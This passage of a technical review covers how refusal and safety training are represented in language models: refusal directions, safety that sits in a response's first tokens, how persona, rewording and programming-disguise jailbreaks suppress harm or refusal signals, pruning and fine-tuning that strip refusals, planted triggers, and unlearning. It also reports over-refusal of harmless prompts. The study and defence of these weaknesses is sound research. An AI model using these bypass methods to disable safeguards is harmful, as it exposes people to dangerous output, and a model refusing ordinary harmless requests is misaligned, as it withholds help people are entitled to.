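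ΔW in the small model came close to this pattern. It wrote mostly to directions that the old weights hardly used, much more so than an update from ordinary instruction tuning did. The comparison with instruction tuning is needed because even a random direction would score high on this measure. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights can use at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random direction would have √(1 − 192/768), or 87%, of its length outside them.

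ΔW also had a clear effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. We would expect this from the overlap rule for a single layer, since the training data included safe requests whose outputs had to stay the same.

As a result, the activations for unsafe requests formed a separate cluster. The researchers measured the spread of each cluster with singular values, one for each direction. After preference optimization at the higher of two learning rates, the activations for unsafe requests differed from one another mainly along a single direction. The largest singular value made up 62% of the total (the nuclear norm) for unsafe requests but only 12% for safe ones.

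The researchers also tested the update by scaling it, replacing the weights with W + α · ΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe requests. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe requests. In this model, safety training therefore added a narrow change that depended little on the rest of the network.

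The evidence from real models is weaker. The researchers compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests with the same operator–operand structure. The chat models separated the two kinds of request, especially in deeper layers, and the weight update (ΔW) in Llama-2 wrote mostly to directions that the base model's weights did not use. But Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning alone, so ΔW includes every change between the base and chat models. Llama's MLP matrices also have more outputs than inputs, so part of the effect would appear by chance.

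### Why successful jailbreaks look safe

The researchers built three imitation jailbreaks for the small model. The table shows how accurately the model carried out these requests after safety training at the higher learning rate. When that training used preference optimization, the model carried out ordinary unsafe requests with 11.8% accuracy.

| Imitation jailbreak | Supervised | Preference optimization | Unlearning |
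|---|---|---|---|
| One safe and one unsafe operator | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| A string that mixes safe and unsafe material | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| An operator missing from the safety data | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The most revealing result is in the last row, where each operator missing from the safety data performed exactly the same substitution as one in the data but had a different symbol. This is similar to a request having the same meaning in two languages. The model had learned to use both symbols before safety training, yet its refusals hardly transferred from one to the other. This result probably exaggerates the problem for real models, which represent synonyms and translations similarly because these occur in similar contexts.

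When a jailbreak succeeded, the model's activations resembled those for safe requests, and ΔW barely changed them. Like (1, 0.1) in the example, the successful inputs had too small a component along the direction that ΔW responds to. The more successful types of jailbreak also came closer to the safe cluster.

However, the researchers analysed only successful jailbreaks. The model was complying in every case, so activations near the output were bound to look like those for requests it carries out. The weak response of ΔW is better evidence because it depends on the layer's input, though in the last two blocks that input already reflects a lot of earlier processing.

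### The refusal direction

Real models also have a direction like the single dominant one in the small model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, the difference between the two averages gave them a direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests and left most of its other abilities about the same. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

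This was strong evidence that something simple controls refusal and that researchers can remove it with little other damage. But the original results also suggested a more complicated mechanism. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), but to only 22.6% when it had the default one. The model apparently had other ways to refuse when its instructions emphasised safety.

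Refusal wasn't completely separate from other abilities either. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing the refusal direction lowered seven models' scores by 3 to 8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They then used gradient descent to find directions that controlled refusal with fewer side effects, and the drop shrank to between 2 and 4 points. Some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

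### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that more than one direction can control refusal. Every model they tested had sets of up to five perpendicular directions where any mixture with no negative amounts controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for refusal directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, and removing more of them together weakened refusal further. This suggests that refusal has partly independent mechanisms, although a search for directions that affect refusal when manipulated can also find ones that the model seldom uses.

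Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, whether the request was harmful or not. The choice of direction instead affected the style of the refusal.

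Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the other requests that it should decline. A sparse autoencoder showed a core of shared features and more specialised ones for particular topics and styles. Safety refusals therefore seem to rely partly on general mechanisms for declining requests. If pretraining or instruction tuning created those mechanisms, safety training amplified them as well as adding new ones.

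### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues' direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent the harm, the refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two using requests that the model handled wrongly, such as harmful ones it answered. The activations for these answered harmful requests mostly grouped with those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction. A few template markers later, at the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped with those for other requests that the model was about to answer.

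To test whether the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues gave a model harmless instructions with an added question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore make a model decline a request that it would still classify as harmless.

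Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A jailbreak can therefore work without making the model classify the request as safe.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports three patterns in successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, measured late in the network at the end of the prompt. Assigning the model a persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both, and only these prompts closely resembled safe ones, as successful jailbreaks did in the small model. Because the model complied with reworded requests despite an active refusal signal, the refusal direction evidently doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

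The harm signal often returned once the model began writing. During the first 32 tokens of the response, it was strong for the persona and rewording jailbreaks but only moderate for the programming disguise. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that recognition of harm strengthens as a harmful response continues, but that it shows clearly only at special markers, such as the one that normally opens the assistant's turn. The models often continued even though they had information about the harm.

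Chua and colleagues tried to repair this by training models to activate the harm and refusal directions together on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. The programming disguise still succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with 35.0% before, because those prompts produced little harm signal to trigger refusal. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the repair. The researchers think it was easy to undo because the repair changed only a small part of the model's activations, which also preserved the model's other abilities.

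### Refusals held in the first few words

Many chat models begin their refusals in nearly the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training mostly affected these opening words.

The researchers first tested base models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when they started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could lower its loss just by making that kind of opening more likely.

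To see whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful answers to the same requests and compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time. At position k they calculated

KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

where x is the request and y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

For example, suppose the base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.9, for an overall probability of 0.45. If safety training lowers the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But it would still complete a harmful answer with probability 0.9 once one had begun. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of harmful answers to Llama-2-7B-Chat, it went on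 to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods cause this. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could correct.

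Their main remedy was to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on the missing examples. They used 256 harmful requests with refusals, and half the time they placed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original responses to preserve its usefulness.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
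| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreak text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, while a measure of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So fine-tuning doesn't have to concentrate its changes in the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different method, preference optimization done in stages. Compared with standard preference optimization, it suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100.

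The second remedy protects the opening tokens when someone fine-tunes the model further. It changes the loss on token t to

−(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(π(yₜ) / π_chat(yₜ)))

where π is the model in training, π_chat is the original chat model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, its influence on training shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. Suppose a token has become 2.7 times as probable as before. With β = 2, which the researchers used for tokens 2 to 5, the token has 24% of its usual influence. With β = 0.1, which they used after token 5, it has 95%.

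After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the researchers used the new loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new loss, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. A company could use this loss in its own fine-tuning service. The loss would not protect a model with published weights, because anyone retraining the model could use the ordinary loss.

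These experiments show that the opening of a response is especially important for safety, but not that refusal depends on only a few weights, which is a different sense of "shallow".

### Three training methods compared

Most studies of refusal examine finished chat models, so they can't separate the effect of the training method from other differences. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead fine-tuned three base models. They used supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each response, and ORPO, a preference optimization method that needs no reference model.

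In each cell below, the first number is the success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of 420 harmful prompts that includes direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The second is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
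| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference optimization | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning did worst on both measures in every model. Preference optimization gave the strongest protection, but the models trained with it refused about a third of the harmless prompts. With reasoning, Gemma refused almost no harmless prompts, though it had to write longer responses.

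The protection was weaker on a second set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning lowered their success rate on Llama only from 55.5% to 45.3%, while preference optimization lowered it to 21.8%.

The comparison also favours preference optimization for reasons that have little to do with the method. Preference optimization needs pairs of good and bad responses, so the researchers trained its models on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The Llama model trained with preference optimization also scored 28.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25% and the model trained with plain supervised fine-tuning scored 35.5%. It may therefore have lost some general ability.

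Each training method gave a model a different refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The circuits also differed by training method. In Llama, an attention head that worked against refusal had the strongest effect after plain supervised fine-tuning. After training with reasoning, the last MLP layer had the strongest effect, and after preference optimization the effect was spread over several MLP layers. The other two models didn't show the same pattern, so these circuits depend on the base model as well as the training method.

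Nguyen and colleagues also pushed activations along the refusal direction to test for side effects. In Llama, a push of strength 10 reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice questions to 0–4%. In Gemma, accuracy hardly changed even at strength 20. They conclude that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. However, the same strength can be a much weaker push in one model than in another. Joad and colleagues needed a strength of 100 to make a Gemma model refuse reliably, but only 2.5 for a Llama model of similar size.

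Based on these results, the researchers describe a trade-off among three goals: keeping refusal from depending on a few fragile components, preserving general ability during safety training, and letting developers correct mistakes with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. In Gemma, for example, preference optimization spread refusal evenly over many components, and adjusting one attention head didn't reduce the model's excessive refusals. In Llama, adjusting the most influential head made the model repeat itself.

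The trade-off appeared in nine fine-tuned models and may not hold for other training methods. But the shallow-safety argument gives a reason to expect tension between the first and last goals, because if a small edit can correct a mechanism, another small edit can probably disable it.

### Whether jailbreaks reveal a separate mechanism

Wollschläger and colleagues note that all machine learning models are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. An image classifier trained from scratch on a single task, for example, can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice, even though it has no earlier behaviour for the attack to bring back. Jailbreaks therefore don't prove that safety training adds only a thin layer, although people often treat them as proof.

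Competing goals could also explain many jailbreaks. Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt that sets these goals against each other might succeed no matter how deeply the network had learned each one. Requests that combined a safe and an unsafe operator created this conflict in the small model. They succeeded 88.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning but only 27.1% after unlearning, so the balance between the goals depended heavily on the training method.

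The gap between recognising harm and refusing it may not be specific to safety training. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no possible answer in 11 models. The models' activations encoded that the questions were impossible, but the models almost never gave a standard refusal, even though nobody was trying to trick them. The direction for recognising an impossible question was nearly perpendicular to the safety refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087.

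If a jailbroken model gives a competent answer to a dangerous question, the knowledge must have survived safety training. That could happen whether the refusal mechanism is separate or shares most of its parts with other abilities.

The internal measurements are better evidence about the mechanism. The persona jailbreaks suggest that recognising harm and refusing are loosely connected, because the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal weakened. The programming disguise is much less informative because it hid the harm from the model almost completely, and even a deeply integrated refusal mechanism would fail if it relied on recognising that harm.

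## Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Jailbreaks change only a model's input, so they can't show which weights its refusals depend on. If safety training added a separate mechanism, researchers should be able to find a small part of the network whose removal stops refusals without affecting anything else. Several groups have found something close to this, but a study of the changes that training makes to the weights found no directions specific to safety. The groups examined which parts a finished model uses, while the study examined how training changes them, so the results may not conflict as much as they seem to.

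### Small parts that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight w by

|w · ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w became zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then selected weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

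That loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing would score about 38% on these tests. A model at 50% has lost about two fifths of its lead over guessing. The result also depends heavily on excluding the weights needed for ordinary instructions. When the researchers removed the weights that scored highest on refusals without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%. The weights that mattered most for refusing were therefore essential to the model in general, and the 3% are those left after the shared ones are excluded.

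*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an on/off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron in two newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 69.7% to 64.2%. Neurons mattered more than heads. Switching off only neurons, 0.32% of them, gave 96.1% harmful answers, while switching off only heads, 8.89% of them, gave 60.2%.

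In the same study, the researchers also planted hidden triggers in the model by fine-tuning and then searched for them. Removing 0.13–0.42% of the neurons largely disabled each trigger and lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Removing a similar share to end refusals lowered it by 5.5 points. Refusal therefore appears to be less separate from the rest of the model than a deliberately planted behaviour.

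Yu and colleagues also report that the safety circuit works by itself, since the model gave no harmful answers when they switched off everything else, about 99% of its heads and neurons. This is weaker evidence, because a network with so little left may write nothing usable, harmful or not.

Other studies looked only at attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that silencing a small group of heads was enough to bypass a model's safeguards. *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (2025) found that silencing 64 safety heads in models that process both images and text also severely impaired general ability. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned from the same base model have overlapping safety heads. Pretraining may therefore largely determine which heads safety training uses, as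 we would expect if safety training amplifies something already in the model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three models before and after safety training by preference optimization. They copied the activations of the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, about 3–6% of the total, from the safety-trained version of each model into the version without safety training. This recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

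These neurons overlapped heavily with the ones that mattered most for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness depended on different patterns of activity in them, as in the earlier example of two neurons that carry refusal along one direction and chemistry along another. But the training method could only turn existing neurons up or down, so we can't tell from this experiment whether ordinary safety training builds new ones.

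### Whether different data lead to the same place

If safety has a fixed place in the weights, researchers should find the same place whichever harmful requests they use to search for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by running four published search methods with ten different sets of requests each. They scored each method by dividing the number of parts found in all ten searches by the number found in at least one.

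For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a method that selects neurons scored 0.62, but only 0.16 after the researchers excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. The scoring rule used by Wei and colleagues fell from 0.29–0.42 to 0.17–0.24 after the same exclusion. The researchers could not reproduce the results of a method that assigns safety to a few consecutive layers.

However, the score can be low even when the regions share a large common core. If nine tenths of each of ten regions were common to all and the remaining tenths never overlapped, the score would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or only 0.47. By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.16 is compatible with a common core of up to two thirds of each region. The results are evidence against a single fixed safety region, but they don't rule out a sizeable stable core.

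### A test of safety subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined weight updates instead of parts. They used two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the official chat model to get an alignment update. They broke this update into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of it lay along each one. If the columns of U are the main k directions, then

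P = U Uᵀ

keeps only the part of a matrix that lies along them. The researchers fine-tuned the chat model again, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and split the new update Δ into PΔ and the remainder, Δ − PΔ. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should change the weights mainly along them, while training on mathematics should not.

The researchers compared the main directions of the alignment update with two controls, directions chosen at random from that update and directions from a random matrix. The share of the new update that lay along the chosen directions, ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², grew in proportion to the number of directions. It was about the same for all three sets, and about the same for harmful answers as for mathematics.

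The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B when the researchers kept half of the possible directions. The two columns come from separate training runs, one on mathematics and one on harmful answers. A language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the new update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the chat model) | 20% | 1.74 |
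| Along the main alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Along random alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Along directions from a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| All of it | 30% | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main alignment directions are simply ones along which any change has a strong effect, good or bad. Their results only partly fit this conclusion. In Llama-2 7B, the main directions produced 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for the controls, and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25%. At this setting, their advantage over the controls was clearly greater for harmfulness than for mathematics in three of the five models and about equal in the other two. Many of the underlying differences are small, but they are compatible with a weak link between these directions and safety.

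In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy both fell further as they removed more directions. Compared with removing random directions, removing the main alignment directions lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so the filter did not isolate the harmful part of the update.

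The third experiment measured how far the main directions of two updates coincide:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ contain the main directions of each update, and k₁ and k₂ are the number of directions in each. In a space of d dimensions, random directions would overlap by max(k₁, k₂) / d on average. For example, if two updates in a 100-dimensional space each had 10 main directions, with three shared and the rest perpendicular, their overlap would be 0.3, compared with an average of 0.1 for random directions.

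Every pair of updates overlapped more than they would by chance. Alignment and harmful training were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model, though we might expect them to be, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. In the main comparison, mathematics and harmful training overlapped most.

The researchers repeated the test with base models they had themselves trained on safe answers, and there the safety update overlapped most with mathematics. But this safety training worked poorly, lowering the harmfulness score of Llama-2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. The official update includes general instruction training, so we would expect it to overlap somewhat with mathematics. Neither comparison isolates the effect of strong safety training.

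Finally, the researchers compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those on mathematics. This result is compatible with a refusal direction, because the overlap measure compares many strong directions at once and a single direction hardly affects it. Two groups of activations can also vary along the same directions while having different averages.

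The tests on weights have a similar limitation. An update to a layer depends on both the layer's inputs and its output errors, but the projection and the overlap measure cover only the output side. Two updates that write to the same output directions in response to unrelated inputs would count as overlapping completely, even though they change the model's behaviour on different requests. Safety could therefore use the same output directions as other abilities but be triggered by different inputs.

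### How both findings can be true

Refusal can depend on one weight even when safety training changes many. Suppose 100 weights that the model also uses for general understanding each add 0.01 to a signal for harm, so the signal is 1 on a harmful request. A single weight v = 2 multiplies this signal, and the model refuses if the product is greater than 1. Setting v to zero ends all refusals and leaves general understanding intact, so a localization study would correctly identify v as a small part that refusals depend on.

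Safety training may nevertheless have raised the 100 shared weights as well as v, and most of its update could be in those shared weights. Someone studying the updates would then be right to conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. The example also suggests how a model could stop refusing without any change to v. If training on another subject lowers each shared weight to 0.004, the signal falls to 0.4, the product falls to 0.8, and the model complies.

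How localized safety looks also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task while freezing the weights most important for safety. Four kinds of attack succeeded 53.8% of the time on average with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4% with half of them frozen. The researchers then rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates, based on the model's activations on harmful requests followed by refusals. In these coordinates, freezing only 10% of the values cut the average to 14.7%. The rewritten matrices compute the same function, so a mechanism that looks scattered among individual weights can be fairly compact along combinations of them.

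An experiment could test whether the learning behind refusal is local, or only the final decision to refuse. Researchers would train two copies of a base model on the same ordinary instructions and add refusal examples for one copy only. In that copy, they would find the parts whose removal ends refusals, then transfer the weight changes inside those parts to the other copy. If the other copy began to refuse harmful requests, including new kinds, the learned change would be as local as those parts. If it refused only after also receiving changes from the rest of the network, only the decision would be local.

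The researchers would need to repeat this with different harmful requests, with random parts of the same size and in more than one coordinate system. Sun and colleagues' study of instruction following gives some reason to expect the second outcome, because the heads that seemed responsible apparently passed on changes made in earlier weights. Chen and colleagues copied only activations, so their safety neurons could also be passing on changes made elsewhere.

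### Why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on 10 ordinary instruction examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, and after 100 examples it failed to refuse 94%. Freezing the weights most important for safety helped only when training was very short. With two thirds of all weights frozen, the rate was 23% after 10 examples and 89% after 100.

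The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism. The example with 100 shared weights suggests that the mechanism may instead stay in place but no longer receive a strong enough signal. Both may happen, and the experiment can't distinguish them.

The overlap rule for a linear layer explains how fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals. Learning to answer harmless requests can also make a model more inclined to answer harmful ones, and the new loss doesn't reward refusing, so training doesn't correct this side effect. On this account, the erosion is a case of catastrophic forgetting.

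*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, October 2026) measured how safety eroded over a series of tasks. The study used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models on code completion, German summarization and science questions, in all six possible orders. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B. Llama's final rate depended on the order, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%, and was highest when science questions came last.

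The models also refused fewer harmless requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Afterwards, it refused an average of 11.1% across three of the orders. This suggests that fine-tuning weakened a general tendency to refuse, though it might also have weakened the model's ability to detect requests that look harmful.

Refusals seem to have been more fragile than the skills the models learned along the way. Average scores on the earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points from their peak. The comparison is rough because those scores are on different scales from the rate of harmful answers, and because the models had practised these tasks recently.

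### Replay as a remedy

A standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some old material into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The examples can teach a model in two ways, which the study separated with the loss

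L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match

The second term trains the model to write the supplied answers. The third, called distillation, penalizes the model for scoring each possible next token differently from its original version. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rate of harmful answers and the second is the rate of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three task orders.

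| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.1% / 4.8% | 5.8% / 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% / 2.8% | 38.3% / 3.5% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% / 28.0% | 1.2% / 24.9% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% / 7.9% | 4.9% / 4.5% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% / 17.3% | 1.4% / 10.5% |

All the replay methods left performance on the new tasks about the same. Distillation mostly kept each model as safe or unsafe as it had been. Training on the supplied answers made both models much safer than before, but they also refused far more harmless requests. On the harder set where Llama had started at 72.4%, Mistral's refusals rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Distillation's success supports the link to forgetting, since replaying the old outputs on 500 prompts was enough to prevent most of the erosion.

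How far the refusal direction moved was a poor guide to safety. In Mistral, it hardly moved under distillation, keeping a cosine of 0.976 to the original direction, and the model still gave harmful answers 46.7% of the time. Training on supplied answers moved it to a cosine of 0.718 and nearly eliminated harmful answers. Training on the tasks alone moved it about as far, to 0.737, but made the model less safe.

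In Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals before fine-tuning and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after training on the supplied answers. The extra safety training may have added a second mechanism beside the old one, or refusal may have moved to a direction or layer that the researchers did not test.

### Safety hidden under later training

In the shallow-safety argument, dangerous knowledge is usually the old ability and safety is the layer on top. But when developers train a safe model further, safety becomes the old ability, and the new training may cover it without deleting it. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that this happens in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering.

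The researchers studied two models that DeepSeek made by training a Llama and a Qwen model on long written reasoning. These models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one test. The researchers then removed neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safe answers. Harmful answers became clearly less common, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a similar effect. Silencing about 3% of attention heads, chosen because they suppress refusal, brought the rate of harmful outputs in reasoning models below 10%.

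Removing parts of the models made them refuse again, which suggests they had not lost the ability. But the pruning experiment was somewhat biased towards this result. The researchers spared the neurons that mattered most for safe answers, and chose how much to prune by checking safety on one of the two tests they reported. A model that reasons less well may also give less harmful answers simply because it is less capable.

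It is also unclear where the surviving mechanism came from. DeepSeek did not start from safety-trained models when it made these two models, so their ability to refuse may come from pretraining or from the reasoning data. Models with a known history of safety training would provide stronger evidence. One is the reasoning model OpenThinker-7B, which was made from a safety-trained Qwen model and gave harmful answers to 43% of requests.

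The researchers repaired OpenThinker-7B by training small LoRA updates for 300 steps to make its activations on harmful requests resemble those of its pruned version. Harmful answers fell to 0%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 93% to 91%. The same method reduced harmful answers from 47% to 3% in a finance model made from a safety-trained Llama.

We would expect such a quick repair if the old mechanism had survived, but light training can also teach refusal to a model that never had it. A relearning test would settle whether the mechanism survived by applying the same repair to a reasoning model without earlier safety training and comparing how many steps each model needs.

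## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Researchers use relearning tests most often to study unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. Unlearning has to delete a mechanism, whereas refusal training can succeed by adding one. If gradient descent mostly adds new circuits, unlearning should tend to leave the knowledge in place and add a mechanism that blocks it.

### What would count as removal

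Unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains material that the model should keep. Three methods come up repeatedly in the research:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as the worse response in preference optimization.
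- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction and keeps its activations on the retain set close to the original ones.

All three can lower a model's score on the material it was meant to forget almost to chance, but the score doesn't show whether the information has left the weights or the model has only stopped expressing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the information, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

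I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a real model, so researchers retrain the model and test how much of the knowledge returns. As in other relearning tests, the fairest comparison is with a model that never learned the material. If the retraining data include the facts in the test, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned them again.

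### Retraining on some facts and testing others

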